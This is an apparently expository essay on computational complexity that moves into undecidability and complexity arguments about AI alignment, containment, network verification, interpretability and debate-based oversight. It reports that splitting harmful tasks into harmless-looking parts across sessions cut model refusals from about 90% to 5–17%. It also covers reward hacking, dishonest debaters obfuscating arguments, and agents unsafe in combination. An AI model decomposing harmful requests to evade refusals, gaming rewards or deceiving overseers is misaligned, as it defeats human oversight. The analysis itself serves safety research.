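An earlier argument by Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow covers the simplest case, in which the questions are random and their distribution doesn't depend on the formula. Suppose the reduction asks ten questions per run, and 30% of such questions have the answer "yes". A prover can then convince a verifier that a formula is unsatisfiable. The verifier runs the reduction 10,000 times and sends the prover all 100,000 questions. The prover must supply a proof for each "yes", so it can lie only by answering "no" when the truth is "yes". The number of true "yes" answers is almost certainly between 28,500 and 31,500. If the verifier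 insists on at least 28,500 proofs, the prover can tell at most about 3,000 lies. Each lie spoils at most one run, so most of the runs still give the right result.

Unsatisfiable formulas would therefore have short proofs, given a little fixed information for each input length, such as the 30% figure. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its third level, so further "there is" and "for every" conditions would not define any new problems. Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the argument to non-adaptive questions that depend on the formula.

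The theorem doesn't rule out two kinds of reduction. Adaptive reductions, which include several of the lattice reductions, make later queries that depend on earlier answers. A reduction could also examine the average-case method's code instead of only querying it. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma used this idea to construct, for any fast program for satisfiability, a distribution of formulas on which that program performs badly. The distribution depends on the program, though, and nobody has found a single distribution that a fast program can sample and on which all fast programs for satisfiability perform badly. So even a proof that P differs from NP would not, as far as anyone knows, show that NP contains a problem that is hard on average.

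### A program that prints the answer

Average-case theory still deals with infinitely many inputs, but a single question with a fixed answer has no hardness in standard complexity theory, because some program prints the answer. Finding the smallest number of comparisons that sorts sixteen items took a huge computer search, yet a program that prints "46" solves the problem immediately. Even for P versus NP, either the program that prints "equal" or the one that prints "different" is correct.

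*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) examines a practical difficulty that this causes in cryptography. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string, and it is collision-resistant if people cannot find two messages with the same hash. The hash function SHA-1 has 160-bit outputs. There are 2^161 − 1 strings of at most 160 bits but only 2^160 possible outputs, so at least two of those strings must have the same hash. A short program that prints such a pair almost instantly therefore exists. Rogaway explains that collision resistance must mean that no efficient program for finding collisions is "known to man", rather than that none exists, and this seems impossible to define mathematically.

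In 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published a collision for SHA-1. People then knew a program that prints a SHA-1 collision, but the function and the set of such programs were the same as before. *A footnote on collision-resistance* makes the same point about SHA-512, for which no collision is known.

The usual solution is to replace the single function with a large family of functions, each identified by a public key. An attacker's program must find collisions for a randomly chosen key, so it cannot just print one stored pair. Rogaway objects that this doesn't describe SHA-1, which the US standards agency published as one fixed function. Another solution is to let the output length n grow without limit, since a single program cannot store a collision for every n. This fails if the attacker may use a different circuit for each length, because each circuit can contain a collision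 for its own length.

A typical theorem about hash functions states that if an efficient attack on a signature scheme exists, then so does an efficient program for finding collisions. For a fixed hash function this is trivially true, since the collision-finding program always exists. Rogaway's own solution is to have the theorem give an explicit recipe for turning any attack into such a program.

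For example, suppose a scheme signs a message by hashing it and then signing the hash. An attacking program A obtains signatures on messages of its choice and then, with probability 10%, produces a valid signature on a new message. If the new message has the same hash as an earlier one, the two messages form a collision. Otherwise, A has forged a signature on a hash that nobody signed, which breaks the underlying signature method. Rogaway writes out one program that looks for the collision and another that uses the forgery, and their probabilities of success add up to at least 10%.

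Anyone who knows how to forge signatures therefore knows how to do at least one of two things that people believe nobody can do. The theorem is useful as long as that belief is true, but it provides no evidence for the belief.

### Measuring the difficulty of one object

Several researchers have tried to define difficulty so that printing the answer doesn't count as an easy solution. Most of their definitions build on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string.

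Pekka Orponen, Ker-I Ko, Uwe Schöning and Osamu Watanabe proposed **instance complexity**. For a given formula and time limit, it is the length of the shortest program that correctly decides whether the formula is satisfiable and is never wrong about any other formula. The program must always finish within the time limit, but it may answer "don't know" for other formulas. A program that always answers "satisfiable" doesn't qualify, because it is wrong about unsatisfiable formulas. A program can store the formula and its answer and reply "don't know" to everything else, but it must then be about as long as the formula's shortest description. A formula is hard if no program much shorter than that description works.

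This definition fits well with ordinary complexity theory, because if P differs from NP, the instance complexity of formulas grows without limit. Suppose instead that, for some polynomial time limit, programs of, say, at most 1,000 bits were enough for all formulas. There are fewer than 2^1001 such programs, so one could run all those that are never wrong and still finish in polynomial time. At least one would give a definite answer, so satisfiability would be in P.

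For a single question, however, the measure depends heavily on the programming language. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most the length of an interpreter, which is a constant. This constant becomes unimportant for an infinite family of ever longer inputs, but it can exceed the instance complexity of one formula. One could choose a language with a one-letter command that solves exactly that formula. A short question also can't have a high instance complexity, because the program that stores it is short too. P versus NP, for example, can be stated in a few lines, so its instance complexity is low however much work it takes to settle.

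Charles Bennett's **logical depth** measures time. His first idea, which *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes, was to define a string's depth as the running time of its shortest program. But a slow program might be only one bit shorter than a fast one, and a slight change of programming language could make the fast one shorter. Bennett therefore defined a string's depth at significance level b as the shortest running time of any program that prints it and cannot itself be compressed by more than b bits.

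A program that stores the "yes" and "no" answers for the first million formulas needs up to a million bits, while a short program can recompute the list by trying every setting of each formula's variables. The program that stores the list can be compressed to roughly the length of the short one, so it doesn't count toward the list's depth unless b is very large. If every short program is slow, the list is deep. A million coin tosses are shallow, because no program that produces them is much shorter than one that stores them.

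The slack doesn't fully solve the problem. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, found an infinite sequence of strings whose depth grows faster than any computable function at one value of b but is computable at the next, a single bit away. Logical depth is also a property of the answer rather than the question, and the answer to a yes-or-no question is a single bit, which is always shallow.

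For a mathematical theorem, one could instead use **the length of its shortest proof**. This also depends on the language, here the axioms and rules of inference. The pigeonhole formulas need exponentially long proofs by resolution, but Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that they have polynomially long proofs if abbreviations are allowed. Kurt Gödel had pointed out in 1936 that stronger axioms can shorten some proofs enormously. In the extreme case, adding the theorem itself as an axiom gives it a one-line proof. Proof length also differs from the difficulty of finding a proof. Levin (2022) notes in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that shorter proofs may be much harder to find.

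### Levin's universal search

Levin's own measure defines the difficulty of a problem as the smallest value of ℓ + log₂ T over all programs that find and check a solution, where ℓ is the program's length in bits and T is the number of steps it takes. A 100-bit program that takes 2^30 steps gives a sum of 130, while a 60-bit program that takes 2^50 steps gives 110. A program may print a stored answer, but each stored bit adds 1 to the sum. One can therefore ask how hard it is to find a proof of a single theorem, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, and not just proofs in general.

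Universal search is an algorithm that corresponds to this measure. In round k, it runs every program of length ℓ ≤ k bits for 2^(k−ℓ) steps and checks its output. If no program is the beginning of another, each round takes at most about 2^k steps. Suppose some 50-bit program would find and check a solution in 2^30 steps. Universal search then finds a solution by round 80, after fewer than 2^81 steps in total, which is at most 2^51 times as many as that program takes.

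Levin published the theorem in 1973 but, as *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) notes, gave no indication of how to prove it. For satisfiability, the theorem gives one algorithm that finds solutions at most a constant factor more slowly than any other algorithm, apart from polynomial extra time. If P equals NP, this algorithm already finds a solution to every satisfiable formula in polynomial time.

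The constant makes universal search useless in practice. It doubles with each bit of the competing program, so for a program of just ten bytes it is about 10²⁴. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, shows that if the constant grew only polynomially with the length of the competing program, P would equal NP. For every satisfiable formula, there is a program that stores a solution and prints it when given the formula. Its length and running time are proportional to the formula's length. Universal search would be slower than this program by only a polynomial factor, so it would solve every satisfiable formula in polynomial time.

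Levin doubts that the constants have to be so large in practice. Levin's hunch is that people have an efficient general method of guessing, because they prove difficult theorems with brains that evolved for "jumping in trees". Levin formally asks whether every algorithm for a problem such as colouring graphs can be made ten times faster on infinitely many inputs, a question that was still open in 2022.

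Universal search also needs a way to check answers. If a formula is unsatisfiable, no program ever prints a solution, so the search runs forever. If the answer is only "yes" or "no", one short program prints "yes" and another prints "no" almost immediately, and the search cannot check which is right.

Marcus Hutter's variant replaces the check with a proof. It searches for programs together with proofs that they are correct, and runs the fastest one found so far. It takes at most five times as long as any provably correct program, plus an amount of time that doesn't depend on the input. That added time is exponential in the length of the program and its proof, so a proof of 1,000 bits could add about 2^1,000 steps. The proofs also require a formal definition of a correct answer.

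## Undecidability arguments about AI alignment

Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable extends easily to almost anything else a program might do, including causing harm. It shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program, but a developer needs a guarantee only for the program they intend to run. The theorem therefore doesn't support some researchers' conclusion that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently advanced AI system.

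### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A program's behaviour here means which output, if any, it gives for each input, so the theorem covers properties such as outputting a prime number for every input. It does not cover properties of the program's text, such as being shorter than 1,000 lines, which is easy to check.

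Suppose a program S could decide whether any program has some such property. Assume that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property (if it has it, use the opposite property instead). Let Q be a program that has it. S could then be used to find out whether any program M stops on an input w:

1. Write a program N that, on any input x, first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then does whatever Q does on x.
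2. If M stops on w, N behaves exactly like Q and has the property. If M never stops, N loops on every input and lacks it.
3. Give N's text to S. If S answers that N has the property, M stops on w. Otherwise, M runs forever.

This would solve the halting problem, so S cannot exist.

### The containment argument

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the same idea to harm. They imagined a superintelligent machine that runs a program R on an input D describing the state of the world. A containment algorithm must block the run if it would harm people and allow it otherwise, so it needs a function Harm(R, D) that always gives the right answer.

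No algorithm can compute Harm, a function that determines whether a given program will harm people. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then does something that harms people. HaltHarm causes harm exactly when T stops on I, so anyone who could compute Harm could solve the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues connected this with superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any Turing machine and had at least one harmful action available. They acknowledged that people use smartphones every day without proof that they are safe, but doubted that we could rely on the same practical safety with superintelligence. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, presented the theorem as a prediction.

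They also cited Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether a machine is intelligent. Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem covers only inputs and outputs. Intelligence plausibly depends on speed as well, and a machine could leak a secret by writing it in memory without ever outputting it. This criticism is fair, but no algorithm can always decide whether a program will leak a secret in this way, because a program that runs M on w and then writes a secret in memory leaks it exactly when M stops.

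Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made broader claims, including that advanced AI is unverifiable and uncontrollable. One of his arguments, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is that no AI can follow every order, because an AI told "Disobey!" disobeys if it obeys and obeys if it disobeys. The argument works against what Yampolskiy calls explicit control, where an AI takes every order literally. But an AI that ignored contradictory orders and followed all the others would be under control in any ordinary sense.

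Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list dozens of such results and grade their proofs. They count the unverifiability and uncontainability of AI as proved and its unexplainability as unproved. They rate the proof of uncontrollability as valid "under degenerate conditions" but not fully rigorous. They conclude that the results based on undecidability and similar limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. This is right as a claim about every possible system, but it doesn't rule out a security proof for a particular one.

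### All programs and one program

Undecidability means that for every checker, there is some program that it fails to judge correctly. Different checkers may fail on different programs, and no single program makes them all fail, because the question about that program has a yes-or-no answer and some trivial checker just prints the right one. A developer's concern is whether they can find a proof for their own program.

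This is the main point of *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They compare the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

Programmers have found such proofs for useful software. One example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls access to memory and hardware. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took some 20 person-years, including work on the tools. It assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

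Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss this kind of verification for superintelligent machines, partly because developers would write them in Turing-complete languages, which can express any algorithm. But seL4 is written in C, which is also Turing-complete, and the fact that one could write HaltHarm in C doesn't make seL4 any harder to verify.

The paper illustrates the difficulty of containment with busy beavers, but this example now supports the opposite point. Busy beavers are the Turing machines that, for a given number of states, write the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. No algorithm can identify them for every number of states. The paper mentions about 40 five-state machines that researchers believed, but had not proved, would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that all of them run forever, and a computer checked the proof.

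The assumption that a superintelligent machine can run any program is meant to extend undecidability results about the set of all programs to a single program. A single program can raise an undecidable question. For example, no algorithm can decide for every input whether HaltHarm will cause harm. But a developer would first ask whether HaltHarm is harmful on at least one input, and wouldn't release it because it obviously is.

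CSER replies that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That restriction may be unnecessary. An insulin pump could let an arbitrary program calculate a dose, stop the program after one second, and deliver that dose or five units, whichever is smaller. If the program hasn't finished, the pump delivers nothing. As long as only this delivery step can operate the pump, no dose will exceed five units, whatever the program does. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the same kind of isolation in their proof, which assumes that running the program T cannot itself harm anyone.

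However, some individual programs are hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The safe stays shut if and only if the conjecture is true, which nobody had proved or disproved as of November 2026. But a developer who wants the safe to stay shut can delete the instruction to open it.

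### Time limits

Whether a program causes harm, like whether it halts, becomes decidable with a time limit, because one can run the program in isolation until the limit. Real computers also have finite memory. A computer with m bits of memory and no new input has at most 2^m possible states. If it runs for more than 2^m steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will never stop.

These methods can be extremely slow, since 2^m is 2^1,000,000 for a single megabit of memory. Pérez-Acle uses a diagonal argument like the one behind the time hierarchy theorem to prove that any checker that is always right about a program's first T steps must itself take about T steps on some programs. With limits on time and memory, checking is therefore always possible in principle, and the question is how much computation it takes.

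A limit on running time also doesn't limit a program's effects. A program can send one email and stop within a second, but the consequences may last for years.

### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

The theorem rules out a checker that always correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe", but not one that sometimes answers "unknown". For example, a checker could approve a program if nothing in its text can open the safe, and answer "unknown" otherwise. This checker would always finish and never approve a program that opens the safe. Java compilers similarly reject any program that might use a variable before giving it a value, including some programs that never would.

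Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions are possible, but at best with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". However, these errors can all be rejections of safe programs. A checker that approves only programs it can prove safe will reject some safe ones but never approve a harmful one.

Such a checker will always reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows that any n-bit set of rules that never approves an unsafe program must also reject some safe program of about n bits. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, though, the problem was "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that it mostly affects programs designed to cause it. This is only weak evidence about real software, since developers don't write random programs. However, they can rewrite a rejected program until it passes.

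How much a checker can establish also depends on the rule. If a program breaks the rule "never open the safe", anyone who watches long enough will see the violation. For the rule "every customer eventually gets an answer", no method can confirm every violation or every case of compliance, because a customer who is still waiting might get an answer tomorrow. Adding a deadline removes part of this difficulty, because anyone watching can see a violation once the deadline passes.

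### Machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building AI systems from a limited set of parts that are known to be aligned, using only operations that preserve alignment.

They describe alignment with a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. For any model that always halts, a simple filter then guarantees alignment in this sense:

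1. Run the model on the input.
2. Apply the judge function to the input and the model's output.
3. If the result is "true", release the output. Otherwise, release a default output that is known to pass.

The guarantee holds even if nobody understands how the model works. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple operations. A language model halts if developers limit the length of its answer. But an agent, which runs a language model in a loop and acts on the results, might never produce a final output to check. Melo and colleagues therefore require agents to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, for example by using a counter.

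They also suggest subtracting a penalty from the system's reward that grows with time, so that the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds the reward for any task. This is weaker than a counter because it works only if the system tries to maximize that reward, which is part of what an alignment proof would have to show.

Melo and colleagues stress that proving a system halts does not prove it is aligned. Their biggest unsolved problem is the judge function, which they assume somebody has already written. Writing one is easy for "deliver at most five units", but not for "don't harm anyone". Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property counts as harm, and how likely a harm must be before a machine has to avoid it. If the judge function accepts harmful outputs, the filter will release them even though the proof is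 correct.

A filter that looks at one output at a time can also miss harm that is spread over several. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites an experiment in which models refused 88.3–96.4% of harmful tasks. When the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking parts and used a separate session for each, the refusal rate fell to 5.5–16.6%. The paper also shows that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, so a proof of safety would have to cover the combination.

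*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) raises a different objection to Melo and colleagues. The paper concedes that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But no single algorithm can do this for every possible finite configuration, and an AI that rewrites itself might turn into any of them. The paper also proves that for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will preserve its safety status. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a permanent guarantee.

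That conclusion doesn't follow. A program could print a number and, every day, replace itself with a program that prints the next number. Its behaviour would keep changing, but it is easy to prove that it would only ever print numbers. Developers could also let a system modify itself only if it supplies a proof that the new version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option but considers it a sacrifice, because the system would have to give up safe improvements whose proofs are too complex.

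### Trained networks

The best defence of the undecidability argument is that modern AI systems, unlike seL4, are not written with a proof in mind. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a language model until its outputs score well, and there is no particular reason why the result should have a manageable proof of safety. Melo and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend new architectures with built-in guarantees over attempts to understand models that have already been trained. The existence of provably safe programs helps little if they don't include the ones companies are building.

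Franco and Gershenson add that today's agents combine a language model with a general-purpose computer. The model alone does a limited amount of computation for each word, but with external memory and the ability to write and run code, the agent can in principle run any program. In their proof, an agent runs a program p and then, if p stops, runs a dangerous program. Deciding whether this agent is safe on a given input means deciding whether p stops.

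Like HaltHarm, this agent is dangerous by design, so the proof doesn't show that real agents are impossible to verify. But it weakens CSER's suggestion that developers could avoid arbitrary programs, because coding agents now write and run new programs all the time. Developers can still put proven limits around such an agent, like the maximum dose in the insulin pump, but these only prevent harms that somebody has specified.

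*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites undecidability among its reasons for calling alignment unsolvable, while allowing that narrow versions of the problem may be solvable. Rice's theorem doesn't imply that trained networks are too complicated to prove safe, though they may well be. The theorem would still hold if developers wrote every AI system by hand and proved it safe. To show that the difficulty is intrinsic, one would have to prove that no practical method can produce a capable system together with a proof of its safety, and undecidability doesn't rule out such a method.

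## Complexity results about checking and overseeing AI systems

An ordinary neural network always halts, so a program can determine whether some input makes the network misbehave, once somebody has defined misbehaviour precisely. However, several theorems show that natural versions of this task are computationally hard in the worst case if P differs from NP. Other theorems show that if two AI systems argue in front of a weak judge, the judge can check much more than it could work out alone.

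### Verifying a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The verification problem is to decide whether some input to a given network meets one list of linear conditions while the resulting output meets another. For example, one might check whether a network that warns pilots can report no conflict when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

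The problem is in NP. Someone who claims that such an input exists can list which units have a positive sum, which leaves a system of linear inequalities that a program can solve in polynomial time.

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete by turning 3-SAT formulas into networks. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with literals a, b and c becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network's output is the sum over all clauses. Take this formula again:

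(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or z)

With x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0, the output is 3. Changing x to 1 makes the last clause fail, so the output drops to 2. The output can reach 3 if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

The reduction must also exclude fractions such as x = 0.5. One way is to require that x − max(0, 2x − 1) equals 0, which for x between 0 and 1 happens only at the two ends. (The condition that Katz and colleagues give for this step lets 0.5 through, but this replacement repairs the proof.)

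Unless P equals NP, then, no polynomial-time method can verify every ReLU network. The theorem doesn't rely on ETH. ETH would also have implied that verification takes exponential time in the number of units, but the refutation of ETH removed the support for that bound. A different bound still has support, because the clause formula works for clauses of any length. A method that took 2^(0.99n) steps for n inputs, times a polynomial in the network's size, would refute the still-open assumption about satisfiability with clauses of any length.

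In practice, verifiers do much better than the worst case. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations to consider. The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, which is a standard way to solve linear inequalities. It lets some units break the ReLU rule temporarily and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only if the repairs keep failing. Earlier dedicated tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of 45 networks with 300 units each, from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. One property was that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to a type of network common in image recognition, also notes that many problems need no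 splitting.

Other verifiers have since proved properties of image classifiers with millions of weights, mostly that small changes to a particular picture don't change its label. Large language models are far bigger, and nobody knows how to write "don't harm anyone" as a list of linear conditions on a network's outputs.

### Finding the neurons behind a behaviour

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network does by looking inside it. One approach is to search for a circuit, a small group of neurons that produces a particular behaviour. These circuits have little to do with the logic circuits of complexity theory.

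*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of this search in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made of successive layers of neurons. In the basic version, the task is to take a network, an input and a number u, and find at most u neurons that on their own produce the same output as the whole network on that input. The table shows how hard this and some related tasks are.

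| Task | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most u neurons that give the network's output on their own | NP-complete | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find up to k neurons in a given group whose removal changes the output, or show that there are none | NP-complete | NP-hard |
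| Find neurons that respond to every example in one list and to none in another | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find a group that gives the output on its own, and one neuron it cannot do without | Polynomial time | Open |

The first row shows that the difficulty of checking an explanation depends on which inputs it has to cover. To check a proposed group on one input, a program runs the network and the group once each and compares the results. To check it on all inputs, the program may have to consider 2^100 cases for a network whose input is 100 bits. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the test data but not elsewhere.

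The basic search remains hard even if we look only for small circuits or only at shallow networks. This result relies on the assumption about finding k mutual friends, which the refutation of ETH did not disprove. Adolfi and colleagues also show that several kinds of approximation are hard.

The task in the last row is easy because it requires much less. If removing all of a million neurons changes the output, then when they are removed one at a time, in any order, the removal of some neuron must change the output after the earlier removals have left it the same. Binary search finds such a neuron in about 20 runs of the network. The neurons that remain just before its removal are sufficient to preserve the output, but would not be without it. However, that group may still contain thousands of neurons that contribute nothing.

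Removing useless neurons one at a time also doesn't guarantee a minimal group, which is a sufficient group with no smaller sufficient group inside it. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing only one of them changes the output, so a program that tests them separately keeps both, although it could remove them together. The complexity of finding a minimal group is an open problem when there is no limit on the group's size.

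These are worst-case results, and training might produce networks whose structure makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues say that the evidence so far is against this, because existing search methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't match the network. That shows that the methods are unreliable, but not that trained networks are as hard to search as the worst ones. The NP-complete versions can also be translated into satisfiability problems and given to the solvers that work well on chip designs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

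Standard cryptographic assumptions imply further limits on what any efficient method can detect by inspecting a model or filtering its inputs and outputs.

### How much people and AI systems must communicate

The hardness results so far depend on unproved assumptions. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proves lower bounds without such assumptions by counting bits of communication instead of steps of computation. Nayebi considers N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. Each task has a set of D possible states of the world and an objective that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and information, and exchange messages. They agree if, for every task and every two agents, their expected values for the objective differ by at most ε, with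 probability greater than 1 − δ.

For some objectives and starting beliefs, every protocol must exchange at least on the order of M · N² · log(1/ε) bits. This general lower bound holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

For two agents and one task, Nayebi (2025) gives an exact bound of log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits. A counting argument like the one for sorting explains this bound. Suppose the first agent knows a number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the second agent knows nothing about it. With b bits, there are at most 2^b possible conversations, and each leaves the second agent with one estimate. Each estimate is within ε of at most a fraction 2ε of the possible numbers. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the agents therefore need 2^b · 2ε to be at least 1 − δ.

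For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 5.57 bits. A thousand unrelated tasks would need about 5,570 bits, or 700 bytes, which is less than a page of text. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and summing the bound over all pairs for those thousand tasks gives about 31 kilobytes. Even that may be too high, because the proof counts each pair's messages separately, although a single broadcast can inform every agent.

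The bound is prohibitive only if the number of tasks, M, is astronomical. If every state described by 100 bits needed its own objective, M would be 2^100. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable", and recommends agreeing on a short list. But the theorem concerns objectives chosen to make agreement difficult. It doesn't show that human values have that many unrelated parts, and if the parts are related, settling one question may settle many others.

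Nayebi's other lower bounds also rest on no unproved conjecture, but each covers only certain protocols:

- In a "smooth" protocol, the agents' beliefs must end up sufficiently close together compared with how far apart they started. The bound becomes M · N² · (ν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures the initial distance between the beliefs. Since ν is at most 1, this adds very little.
- In the second kind, each bit may change the relative likelihood of two states only by a limited factor, and the agents must first reach a common starting belief by a prescribed route. Here the bound is M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)). With a million states and ν = 0.1, the first term alone is 100,000.
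- In the third kind, agents learn about one another's beliefs by drawing random samples. If two agents' beliefs differ by only ν, they may need about 1/ν samples. A difference that concerns a one-in-a-million event can take about a million samples to notice.

Nayebi infers from the last two bounds that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", meaning that AI systems are bound to find ways to score well without doing what people wanted. This goes beyond the theorems. Random sampling misses rare dangers, but an overseer can also look for them deliberately, as Nayebi recommends, and the theorems don't show that an AI would exploit what the overseer missed.

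Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible, with about M · N² · D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages if the agents have unlimited computing power. If the agents have limited computing power and must be hard to tell from perfectly rational ones, even two that share a starting belief and need to agree only to within 1/2 on a single task would take an estimated 10^(10^13) steps. This is an upper bound for one protocol, so it doesn't show that the agents need anywhere near that many.

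Agreement is also different from alignment. An AI system could know exactly what people value and still pursue something else, and a system that reliably stopped when told to would be safer even if it disagreed with people about many things.

### Debate before a weak judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. They proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible.

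Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that a certain program answers "yes" after 2^50 steps, which is far too many for the judge to run:

1. Alice states what the program's memory contains halfway through.
2. If the original claim is false, at least one half of the run must contain an error. The other debater, Bob, picks a half to dispute.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half. After 50 rounds, a single step is left.
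4. The judge checks that step.

If Alice is right, every statement along the way can be true, so Bob has no error to exploit. If Alice is wrong, Bob can always keep the error inside the disputed part. The theorem does not depend on any unproved assumption.

Since IP equals PSPACE, a single prover can convince a judge of the correct answer to any PSPACE problem. But the proof that IP equals PSPACE turns a formula into a polynomial, and nobody has a formula for human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore treats human judgement as an oracle, which the judge can consult but not analyse. IP = PSPACE fails for some oracles, but the argument for debate still works because the last disputed step can be a single question to a person.

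A serious practical weakness of the original theorem is that an honest Alice may have to run a program for 2^49 steps to state the contents of its memory after 2^49 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which honest debaters need only about T log T steps for a computation of T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one version, Alice writes out the entire computation, Bob names one place where it goes wrong, and the judge checks only that place. The number of questions people must answer stays the same however long the computation is. An AI system could thus draft a long contract, and a person would have to judge only the passage in dispute.

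People don't always give the same answer, so another version allows for randomness. In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of a flaw. Alice must estimate what fraction of people would agree that the study has this flaw, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters and compares their answers with the estimate.

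The number of human answers this version needs grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in people's answers can affect the final result. For a computation of T steps, K can be as large as T, and then the debate doesn't reduce the human work at all. Even in the best case, K = 1, where the number of answers is constant, the protocol as printed takes about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The constants were chosen to make the proof work and could surely be smaller.

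When answers aren't random, the judge may have to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits that a judge reads from the debate and the input. Suppose the question is what a logic circuit of a million gates outputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number (20 bits), its value (one bit) and its two inputs (one bit each), or 23 bits in total. In general, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough for a circuit with s gates. Every problem that debate can decide efficiently needs only on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input.

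This makes it very hard to prove that the judge in a debate must read many bits. If a problem in P required the judge to read at least log₂(n) + 6 bits, it would need circuits of at least 8n gates. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the best known bound for an explicit problem was about 5n. Weis's bound from November exceeds 8n for long enough inputs, but it doesn't imply that the judge must read more. Showing that some problem in P requires 2 · log₂(n) bits would prove a circuit bound of n²/8, which is far beyond anything known.

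### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate works only if someone can write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, given enough time. For longer arguments, the debaters have to break a claim into parts and examine one of them, as in the original proposal. This can fail because a dishonest debater can break up a false claim so that one part must be wrong but neither debater can tell which. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

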